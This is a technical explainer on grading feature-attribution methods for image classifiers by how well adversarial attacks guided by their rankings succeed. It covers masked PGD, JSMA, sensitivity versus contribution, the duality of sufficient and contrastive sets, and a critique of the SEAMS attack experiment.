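# Using adversarial attack success to evaluate explanation methods

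## Explanation methods, adversarial attacks and how the two are combined

Explanation methods for machine-learning models try to show which parts of an input mattered to a prediction. They are difficult to check because, for most models, nobody knows which parts really mattered. One way to check them is to use adversarial attacks, a technique from security research that makes small changes to an input until the model gets it wrong. If an explanation has correctly identified the features the model depends on, an attack focused on those features should succeed more easily than one focused on others.

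Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) "dog". An explanation method gives every pixel a score, and the scores can be shown as a heat map, with the highest scores around the muzzle and ears. An experimenter selects the top 5 per cent of pixels, about 2,500, and runs an attack that may change only those pixels, each by an amount too small for a person to notice. The label might flip to "cat" after six steps. The experimenter then repeats the attack on the original photograph, first with the top pixels from another method's heat map and then with 2,500 random pixels, and runs the same comparison on a few thousand other photographs. The experimenter measures the attack success rate (the share of initially correct predictions that the attack flips), the number of steps to success, and the residual accuracy (how often the model is still right after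 the attack).

An explainer is a method that produces explanations. An attribution is an explanation that assigns one score to each feature, such as a pixel, a word or an app's permission. A guided attack uses an explanation to choose which features to change, or the order in which to change them. The dog example is a masked attack, which is a guided attack that changes only the top-ranked features. The run with random pixels is its random control.

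### How explainers arrive at their scores

The gradient is the explanation method that requires the least computation. For each feature $x_i$, it computes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the model's score $f$ for the predicted class changes with that feature. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all features, and a large absolute value means the score is sensitive to small changes in that feature.

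Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and walks in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so each one measures how much its feature contributes to the output by having its present value instead of its baseline value.

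The output's sensitivity to a feature can differ greatly from the feature's contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. The curve is nearly flat there, so the gradient is only 0.034 and the feature looks almost irrelevant. Yet moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that increase to the feature.

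Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks and scores regions of an image rather than individual pixels. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse and has to be stretched to the size of the image.

LIME needs no gradients. It makes many variants of the input with parts masked, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

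SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. It adds features to the input one at a time in random order and scores each feature by the average change in output when it is added. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions estimate the scores by sampling. They also need a stand-in value for features not yet added, and the choice of value affects the scores.

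Such choices can change the explanation. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and gives all of it to $x_2$ if the baseline is $(1, 0)$. Sarpong and Commey point out that both answers are valid, but they are answers to different questions. Explainers also disagree widely on real models. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six explainers and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone choosing among explainers therefore needs a way to grade them.

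### Adversarial examples, budgets and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input $x$ that is close to an original $x_0$ but makes the model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) formulates the search for one as minimizing the distance $d(x, x_0)$ subject to the label changing. Alternatively, the attacker fixes a maximum distance and lowers the score of the correct class as far as possible within that limit. A fixed distance is convenient for comparing explainers because the same limit applies to all of them. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

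The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change the input, and it is commonly measured with one of three norms. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed features, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attack shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which people rarely notice. With an $L_0$ budget of 8, the attack can change eight pixels to any value, and these may show up as specks. Because an $L_0$ budget limits the number of changed features, the attacker has to choose which ones to change, and a guided attack can use a feature ranking directly to do so. An $L_\infty$ budget allows every feature to change, so the experimenter has to add a mask before the ranking can affect which pixels are changed.

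Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and either queries the model repeatedly or trains a substitute and hopes that inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the original. Explanation methods differ in the same way. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need only outputs, whereas Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM need access to the model's internals. An attack that sees only outputs but follows an Integrated Gradients map is therefore not really black-box, because the map is computed from the model's gradients.

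The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the model's loss for the correct class $c$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is a projection that brings the result back within the budget $\epsilon$. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel rises to 108 in four steps and stays there. PGD stops when the label flips or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of iterations. Liu and colleagues write the step with the raw gradient, but attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget usually use its sign. A masked version applies the step only to the pixels that an explanation has selected.

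PGD and the gradient explainer are close relatives. With the usual cross-entropy loss, and with $f_c$ as the probability that the model gives to the correct class,

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{f_c(x)}\nabla_x f_c(x)$$

so the direction of attack is the gradient explanation with its sign reversed and its length rescaled. Liu and colleagues conclude that many attacks already contain an explanation, whether or not their inventors thought of it that way.

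### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Experimenters want to measure faithfulness, which *EvalAttAI* (2023) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model itself, so that the pixels with high scores are the ones that matter to the model. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. A heat map centred on a dog's face is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relies on the lead and the grass, and looking at the map won't reveal this. Sarpong and Commey summarise the best-known warning, which comes from experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Guided backpropagation, an explainer whose outlines are crisp and convincing, produced much the same picture after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

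The usual measure of faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes input features from highest-ranked to lowest and tracks the model's score for the class. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a current form of the test that removes the highest-scoring regions step by step and tracks accuracy over a set of images, then does the same with the lowest-scoring regions. With a good explanation map, accuracy drops quickly in the first run and slowly in the second.

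But pixels can't simply be deleted from an image. The tester must replace them with something, most often black or the image's mean colour, and *EvalAttAI* objects that the model was never trained to handle such inputs. The score may fall because the explanation ranked the pixels correctly, or because replacing many pixels disrupts the model's predictions regardless of which ones are chosen. One remedy is to retrain the model on images with the pixels already removed and compare the loss of accuracy with that from random removal. This takes a lot of computation, since every point on the curve requires a full training run, and the retrained model differs somewhat from the one whose predictions needed explaining.

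A guided attack leaves the model unchanged. Where the deletion test places a grey patch, the attack makes a limited change chosen to disrupt the model's prediction. The objection that the altered images are unnatural still applies, but the size of the change from the original is now stated.

### Attacks guided by explanations, and two things that resemble them

Papers that mention both explanations and attacks in their titles may report quite different experiments. The explanation may come before or after the attack, and the attack may or may not have to change the prediction.

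A guided attack first generates an explanation, then uses it to try to change the model's prediction. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) applies this method beyond images, to models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code match. On one such model, jTrans, the explainer raised the success rate from 0.78 to 0.91 for the easiest of several attack goals. With looser limits on the attack, the explainer helped less with the hardest goals.

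An attack on the explanation has nearly the opposite aim, which is to change the explanation while keeping the model's output about the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes it as a change from $x$ to $x'$ such that $g(x) \neq g(x')$ while $f(x) \approx f(x')$, where $g$ is the explainer. For example, the classifier still labels a picture "dog", but the heat map now highlights the background. The paper credits the first such attack to Ghorbani and colleagues, who repeatedly took small steps in the direction that changed the explanation most, under an $L_\infty$ limit and with the predicted class held constant. A more recent black-box attack, *eXIAA* (2025), gets its perturbation from the explanation of a different image from the runner-up class. The attacker can also change the model's weights instead of the input,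 and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, treats resistance to this as a separate metric.

If attacks on an explanation often succeed, the explainer is fragile, but it may still be faithful. When the model behaves very differently at two neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation should also differ between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly criticises this line of work for choosing the neighbouring inputs with adversarial attack methods, which makes the explainer's score depend partly on the model's own robustness.

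In the remaining case, the input being explained has already been attacked. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) runs PGD and the related one-step attack FGSM against a neural network that detects intrusions, then compares the attributions before and after, for instance by the overlap between the top-ranked features. It also checks whether the explainers rank the perturbed features highly. It reports an evasion success rate over the samples that the model had classified correctly, but this rate describes only the attack and the network, because the explainers had no part in the attack.

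### From ranking pixels in order to attack, to attacking in order to grade the ranking

Guided attacks are older than their use as a test. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which appeared at a security conference in 2016, took saliency maps, until then a way of visualising what a network responds to, and rebuilt them as a tool for the attacker. Their method is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attacker needs the architecture and the weights but not the training data. At each round the attack computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output $F_j$ with respect to every input feature, and scores each feature for a chosen wrong class $t$:

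$$S(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A feature's score is zero unless increasing the feature raises the model's output for the wrong class and lowers the total output for the other classes. The attack sets the highest-scoring features to their maximum and recomputes the scores, repeating until the label changes or it reaches the limit on how much it may change the input.

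Very few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with sums of 4.5 and −5.9. On handwritten digits, the attack made the model classify samples as whichever other digit the attacker chose with 97.10 per cent success, changing an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

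Papernot and colleagues used the saliency map only as a means of getting the model to output a wrong label. They noted that the map's quality can strongly affect how much distortion the attack needs. Later work turned this observation into a test that keeps the attack the same, changes the map, and grades each map by how much damage the attack does.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added several variants of the attack, including a non-targeted one. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full Jacobian with two gradients, one for lowering the current class's score and one for raising the scores of the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, it took 2.9 per cent of the non-targeted attack's time and succeeded about as often (43.98 against 43.79 per cent with eight changed pixels). It also ran on the much larger images of ImageNet, where the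 older attack ran out of memory.

Gao and colleagues aimed to speed up an attack, not to grade explanation methods, but they included randomly chosen pixels as a baseline. Random choice succeeded on 7.55 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, with 196 pixels changed, it succeeded on 2.97 per cent of images, compared with 54.89 per cent for the saliency ranking. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but two details complicate the comparison. The rates are calculated over all tested images, including those the model had misclassified before the attack. The guided changes on ImageNet were also somewhat larger than the random ones, with an average $L_2$ norm of 9.19 against 7.78, so the ranking was not the only difference between the two attacks.

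## What a successful guided attack shows about an explanation

Anyone planning a guided attack should first decide which property of the model the explanation describes. "These pixels matter to the prediction" could mean that small changes to them would change the output a lot (sensitivity), that their present values account for much of the score (contribution), or that keeping them fixed preserves the prediction whatever happens to the other pixels (a sufficient set). An explanation can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, so the same attack result may count for or against it.

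Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this problem to the idea of faithfulness itself. Anyone testing faithfulness has to decide what the explanation implies about the model, which inputs to compare and how to combine the results. They examine three established measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the marked features (higher is better). Sufficiency is the drop when the tester deletes everything else (lower is better). Infidelity is the average squared error in using the attribution to predict how perturbations change the score (lower is better). Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

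A guided attack is a further measure of this kind. The framework of Shanklin and colleagues rules out tests that use the model's scores to choose the comparison inputs, and PGD uses the model's gradient at every step. One can still define what the attack is looking for without mentioning any search:

$$D(S) = \max_{\delta}\,\big[s(x) - s(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S, \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

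Here $s$ is the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, $S$ is the set of features the attack may change, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The label can flip if $D(S)$ exceeds the original lead $s(x)$. PGD can underestimate $D(S)$ but never overestimate it, so a successful attack proves that the label can flip for that input, but a flip may still be possible when the attack fails.

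### The case for the test

If the marked features drive the prediction, changing them should flip it more easily than changing the same number of other features by the same amount. Because an attack searches for a harmful change, it can reveal features that deletion misses. Suppose a classifier recognises a black cat by its fur, and the tester deletes pixels by painting them black. The image barely changes, so the fur looks irrelevant. An attack could lighten the fur instead. Each success also produces an input that differs from the original only in the marked features, stays within the budget and gets a different label, which anyone can check without judging what the model ought to be looking at.

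The outcome of an attack can depend heavily on which pixels are attacked, as shown by the gap between saliency-ranked and random pixels in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. By contrast, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing perturbation tests often do poorly at distinguishing valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps.

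When a masked attack beats its random control by a wide margin, the ranking contains information about how the model behaves near the input. But "drive the prediction" is ambiguous, and a linear model shows which meaning attack success measures.

### Sensitivity and contribution in a linear model

Let the score be $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with the model answering "yes" when the score is positive. To lower the score, the attacker moves feature $i$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which takes off $\epsilon|w_i|$. The features add up independently, so

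$$D(S) = \epsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$$

When only $k$ features can be chosen, the best choice is the $k$ features with the largest $|w_i|$. The weights are the gradient of the score, so a ranking by sensitivity does best under this attack. The features' current values don't appear in the formula.

Deletion gives a different answer. Setting the features in $S$ to zero lowers the score by

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i$$

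and the best choice is now the $k$ largest values of $w_i x_i$. These are the contributions measured from a baseline of zero, and they are exactly what Integrated Gradients returns for this model.

Take $w = (3, 1, 2)$, $x = (0.1, 2, 0.5)$ and $b = -2.9$. The score is $0.3 + 2 + 1 - 2.9 = 0.4$, so the model outputs "yes". The attacker may change one feature by up to 0.15, and the deletion test sets one feature to zero.

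| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score after attack | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The attack flips the answer only through feature 1, where it changes the score by 0.45. Deleting feature 2 or feature 3 also flips the answer, but deleting feature 1 does not. The gradient ranks the features 1, 3, 2, and Integrated Gradients ranks them in the reverse order. If we test only each method's top feature, the gradient passes the attack test and fails the deletion test, while Integrated Gradients does the opposite. Neither ranking is wrong, so an evaluator who took the failed attack as proof that Integrated Gradients was unfaithful would be faulting it for not measuring sensitivity.

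Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction with an investment model, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $C$ is the capital after ten years. An extra pound is worth far more in the second investment, but the first accounts for more of the final capital if the investor has put more than about 9.5 times as much money into it. They call the two kinds of attribution local and global, although both explain a single prediction. They also say the absolute gradient marks the features that need the least change to move the output the most, which are nearly the features an attacker would choose for a masked attack. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local and global methods separately.

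*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that input × gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, gives little attribution to inputs close to the reference value. In images with a black baseline, dark pixels therefore get low scores. An attack can brighten a dark pixel by 8 steps as easily as a light one, so a contribution ranking may steer the attack away from pixels to which the model is very sensitive.

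The evaluator can make an attack favour features with large contributions by scaling each feature's budget to its distance from zero. Suppose each feature may move by up to half that distance, instead of by a fixed 0.15. The largest possible drop becomes $0.5\sum_{i \in S}|w_i x_i|$. In the example, that is 0.15 for feature 1, 1.0 for feature 2 and 0.5 for feature 3, so the attack now succeeds through features 2 and 3, as deletion does. The usual $L_\infty$ budget favours sensitivity because it lets every feature move by up to the same amount.

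Even with this budget, attacking a feature that counts against the prediction has the opposite effect from deleting it. If we add a fourth feature with weight −4 and value 0.05, and raise $b$ to −2.7 to keep the score at 0.4, the new feature counts against "yes", and deleting it raises the score to 0.6. An attacker with the original fixed budget can increase the feature's value by 0.15, which lowers the score to −0.2. A feature that counts against the prediction is therefore as useful to the attacker as one that counts for it, and an explainer's success may depend on whether the experimenter ranks its scores by absolute value or by signed value.

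A contribution score also doesn't show which way an attack should move a feature. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives an example in which the model is in effect $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ and the input is $(1, -1)$. Integrated Gradients correctly gives each feature a score of +1, since each adds 1 to the output. But moving both features in the direction $(1, 1)$ leaves the output unchanged. A fair masked attack uses such an explanation only to choose which features to move, and computes the direction separately.

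The test's result depends on the size of the budget as well as its shape. In the three-feature example, flipping the answer takes a change of about 0.13 in feature 1, 0.2 in feature 3 or 0.4 in feature 2. One-feature attacks therefore all fail at a budget of 0.1 and all succeed at 0.5, so the test can separate the rankings only at budgets between about 0.13 and 0.4.

Real networks are nonlinear, so an attack can fail because of its search method rather than the explanation guiding it. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, an attack with a budget below 1 can't change the output. A budget of 2 is enough to bring the output down to 0, but PGD would never take a step because the gradient at its starting point is zero.

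### Redundant features

A model might answer "yes" if either of two features is present. For an input with both, each feature alone is a sufficient set, because keeping it is enough to keep the answer. But an attack that removes only one feature fails, because the other still produces a "yes".

The model can be written as the smooth function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Both gradients are zero at $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each feature 0.5, which is a reasonable account of a model that used both features but needed only one. If we add a third feature that the model ignores, a one-feature attack fails whichever feature it changes, so the test can't distinguish a ranking that starts with feature 1 from one that starts with the useless feature. A two-feature attack succeeds only if the ranking puts features 1 and 2 on top. An explainer that correctly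 reported $\{1\}$ as a smallest sufficient set would leave second place in the ranking to chance, so the attack it guides would often fail.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, an explainer that searches for a small region of the image that is enough to preserve the model's output. It adjusts a mask over the image while replacing everything outside the mask with distorted and blurred versions of the same picture, and it penalises large masks. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS selects one strawberry or a few, because one is enough for the model to classify the image as "strawberry". Sensitivity-based methods highlight all the strawberries. An attack confined to the SEAMS region leaves most of the fruit untouched, so it may well fail even if the explanation is perfect.

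### The duality between explanations and adversarial examples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, NeurIPS 2019) establishes an exact relationship between sufficient sets and successful attacks. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take, and a counterexample as a minimal set of values that guarantees some other prediction. Its main theorem states that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, an input could contain both sets of values, and the model would have to give two different predictions for it.

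Their running example is a small model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. It has two explanations for "wait":

- the restaurant has some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

An estimated wait of over 60 minutes is a counterexample by itself because it contradicts both explanations. Another counterexample combines a patron level other than "some", which contradicts the first explanation, with a weekday, which contradicts the second. The last one combines a patron level other than "some" with the top price band. Given all the explanations, one can compute all the counterexamples by finding the smallest consistent combinations of feature values that conflict with every explanation. One can compute the explanations from the counterexamples in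 the same way. To get an adversarial example for a particular input, one takes the counterexample closest to it and copies the remaining feature values from the input.

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the relationship on neural networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They reduced the images to black and white and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. For the "5" they found 20 explanations of one pixel each. If any pixel in the patch is black, the network answers "5" regardless of the other 19. The only counterexample has all 20 pixels white, and the network classifies it as a "6". This is the either-feature model with 20 features instead of two. An attack fails if it leaves even one pixel in the patch black, although each pixel it turned white could have guaranteed the prediction by itself.

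These definitions cover the model's whole input space. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) separates this global result from a second duality that concerns a single input. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds a limit $\epsilon$ on the distance from that input. This version is the closest match to a masked attack. A set of features is sufficient within $\epsilon$ if the prediction stays the same for every input within that distance that keeps those features' values. A set is contrastive within $\epsilon$ if changing only its features, within the same distance, can change the prediction. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set.

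For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if features 1 and 2 are both present, or if features 3 and 4 are both present, and an input has all four. The minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. To change the answer, an attacker has to break both pairs, so the minimal contrastive sets are $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. An attack on $\{1,2\}$ therefore fails, while an attack on $\{1,3\}$ succeeds. On the deletion measures, $\{1,2\}$ gets the best possible sufficiency score and the worst comprehensiveness score, and $\{1,3\}$ gets the reverse. All four features appear in both kinds of set, but they are grouped differently. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a feature always belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set.

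By definition, a masked attack on a set $S$ can succeed within $\epsilon$ exactly when the features outside $S$ are not sufficient within $\epsilon$. Attacking the top 5 per cent of pixels therefore tests whether the other 95 per cent are sufficient. Even if an exhaustive search proves that no attack on the top 5 per cent works, it doesn't show whether those pixels are themselves sufficient.

To test whether the marked pixels are sufficient, the experimenter holds them fixed and attacks all the others. A single successful attack refutes the claim of sufficiency for that input and budget. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves that if changing one feature alone can flip the prediction, that feature belongs to every sufficient set. Likewise, if no single feature can flip the prediction but changing a pair can, every sufficient set contains at least one of the two.

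Sufficiency depends on the budget. Huang and Marques-Silva use a model that returns 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3$, with the input $(1, 1, 1)$. If the total change is at most 1, feature 1 alone is sufficient, because $x_2 + x_3$ can't rise above 3. It is also contrastive, because moving $x_1$ to 0 or 2 changes the output. If the total change may exceed 2, $x_2 + x_3$ can rise above 4 while $x_1$ stays at 1, so feature 1 is no longer sufficient. A larger budget can only add successful attacks, so sufficiency gets harder to meet as the budget grows.

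All of this assumes a search that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, which PGD doesn't guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou, a verification tool that does, on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each network had five input features and 300 hidden units, and a single query could run for up to 4,800 seconds. An image classifier with 50,176 pixels is a very different problem, but their way of handling timeouts is still worth copying. When a query times out, they assume that an adversarial example might exist and keep the feature in the sufficient set, so the set may be larger than necessary but remains sufficient. Someone using PGD should be equally cautious and record a failure as "no adversarial example found".

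### SEAMS and the success rate that should be low

In most of the guided attacks described so far, a high success rate counts in the explanation's favour, but Trędowicz and colleagues count it against the explanation. They ran masked PGD on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, and let it change only the top 5 per cent of pixels selected by each explainer. They describe the test set as 100 correctly classified ImageNet images. For each explainer they reported the attack success rate at a budget of 8/255 and the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, a form of minimum-distortion score. *Rethinking Robustness* describes a similar score for a perturbation restricted to a chosen set of features.

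The comparison included input × gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, and two transformer methods, DAVE and LeGrad.

| Explainer | Success at 8/255, ViT-B/16 | Success at 8/255, DeiT-III-B/16 | Smallest budget, ViT-B/16 | Smallest budget, DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% | 4/255 | 4/255 |
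| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Input × gradient | 97.5% | 61.2% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% | 2/255 | 4/255 |

Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that SEAMS selects more stable evidence than most of the other methods. SEAMS had the lowest attack success rate on ViT-B/16 and tied with SmoothGrad for the lowest on DeiT-III-B/16, and no method needed a larger budget. However, the arrows in their table mark a small budget and a high success rate as better, which contradicts both the caption and the main text. The arrows are probably the mistake, but a reader who looked only at the table would reverse the ranking and take Integrated Gradients, which has the highest success rate on both models, to be the best on that measure instead of the worst.

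Success rates over 100 images should be whole percentages, but the reported rates are not. All five distinct rates for ViT-B/16 fit a total of 81 images, and all five for DeiT-III-B/16 fit 85. Perhaps the experiment started with 100 images and counted only those that each model classified correctly. If so, the gap between SEAMS and LeGrad on ViT-B/16 is four images. The paper also doesn't explain how it combined the smallest budgets of different images into one value, though a median would fit the figures. The experiment had no random control, so readers can't tell whether a success rate of 85.2 per cent is low for an attack on 5 per cent of the pixels.

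The missing control matters more here than in the usual test. If low attack success counts as good, an explainer can look stable by marking pixels that the model ignores, such as blank sky. SmoothGrad's results suggest that this is a practical concern. In a separate test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, filled in the rest by noisy interpolation, and measured the average probability the model still gave the class. On DeiT-III-B/16 this was 76.3 per cent for SEAMS, the best of the nine explainers they tested on that model, and 13.5 per cent for SmoothGrad, the worst. The masked attack had the same success rate with both.

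SEAMS may also have benefited from its compact masks. In another experiment, on ten images, its masks for the class probability on ViT-B/16 averaged 1.5 per cent of the image, whereas the attack always changed 5 per cent. If the masks in the attack experiment were as small, most of the attacked pixels were ones that SEAMS had treated as replaceable. The paper notes elsewhere that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels, which affects its score in tests with a fixed number of pixels.

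The interpolation test is much better evidence than the attack that the SEAMS regions are sufficient. The attack also shows that these regions are somewhat harder to exploit than most of the alternatives, possibly because the model can use similar evidence elsewhere in the image. That result reflects redundancy in the image as much as it reflects the explanation.

### Which result counts in an explanation's favour

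The direction of the test depends on what the explanation reports, and for sufficient sets the experimenter also has to attack different features.

| What the explanation reports | Features to attack | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The marked features, with the same small budget for each | Higher success than the random control |
| Contribution | The marked features, with budgets proportional to their distance from the baseline | Higher success than the random control |
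| A contrastive set | The marked features | Success on the input in question |
| A sufficient set | All the unmarked features, with the marked ones held still | Lower success than when a random set of the same size is held still |

A low attack success rate on the marked features, as in the SEAMS experiment, supports the narrower claim that the selected evidence withstands small changes. This result is worth reporting only for explanations that have already passed a test of sufficiency.

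The last row of the table is a very demanding test for image models. On ViT-B/16, changing 5 per cent of the pixels by up to 8/255 flipped at least 85 per cent of the predictions, whichever of the six explainers was used to select the pixels. An attack free to change the other 95 per cent would probably succeed on nearly every image, whichever pixels were held fixed. Every explainer would then fail, and the experimenter could not tell which was better. The experimenter can lower the attack budget until some attacks fail, or settle for a weaker claim, such as the one SEAMS optimises for, that the marked pixels preserve the output when blurred and distorted content replaces the rest.

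## Ways of steering an attack with an explanation

An experimenter can use an explanation to choose which features an attack may change or which it must leave alone. The explanation can also set the order in which the experimenter undoes the changes made by a successful attack. These choices greatly affect the results. SHAP scores near the top in one published comparison but barely above a random ranking in another that measures almost the same thing.

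### Masked attacks

In a masked attack, the experimenter computes the attribution once, on the original input, and builds a mask $m$ with $m_i = 1$ for the $k$ highest-ranked features and $m_i = 0$ for the rest. PGD then runs as usual, except that the mask multiplies each update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, c)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for feature-by-feature multiplication, so the mask affects which pixels move but not their direction.

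The size of the mask is the most obvious choice that can favour one explainer over another, but there are others. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the experimenter has to decide whether the mask selects whole pixels or single values, and use the same rule for every explainer. Many versions of PGD start by adding random noise within the budget, which changes pixels outside the mask unless the experimenter masks the noise too. With an $L_2$ budget, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length before each step, and the experimenter should apply the mask before that division. Otherwise an attack on low-gradient pixels takes shorter steps than an attack on high-gradient ones, which inflates its steps to success.

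Another complication is that some explanations are coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers about 1,024 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The top 5 per cent of the map is therefore a patch of two or three cells, while the top 5 per cent from the gradient explainer can include 2,500 separate pixels from anywhere in the image.

The experimenter can also recompute the ranking as the image changes, as JSMA does in every round. This usually makes the attack stronger, but the result then depends partly on explanations of the perturbed images, even though the goal was to explain the prediction for the original image.

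### CAMERAS and the soft mask

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) used a softer mask. Its explainer, also called CAMERAS, is a variant of Grad-CAM that produces sharper maps. It enlarges the image in steps to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, collects the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer at each size, scales them to the original image size and averages them. It then multiplies gradients and activations point by point, whereas Grad-CAM gives each activation map a single weight. The supplement reports an average time of 0.44 seconds per image on a ResNet, compared with 0.07 seconds for Grad-CAM and 26.4 seconds for RISE, which queries the model on many randomly masked copies of the image.

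To guide the attack, they add a penalty to the objective that PGD minimises:

$$\min_{p}\; J(x + p,\, \ell) + \beta\,\big\|p \odot (1 - \Psi)\big\|_2$$

Here $p$ is the perturbation, $\ell$ is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the clean image, and $\Psi$ is the explanation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changes to a pixel with $\Psi = 1$ are not penalized, and changes to a pixel with $\Psi = 0$ receive the full penalty. Jalwana and colleagues set $\beta$ to 50 by trial. If $\Psi$ were a 0/1 map and $\beta$ were very large, the penalty would act like the hard mask.

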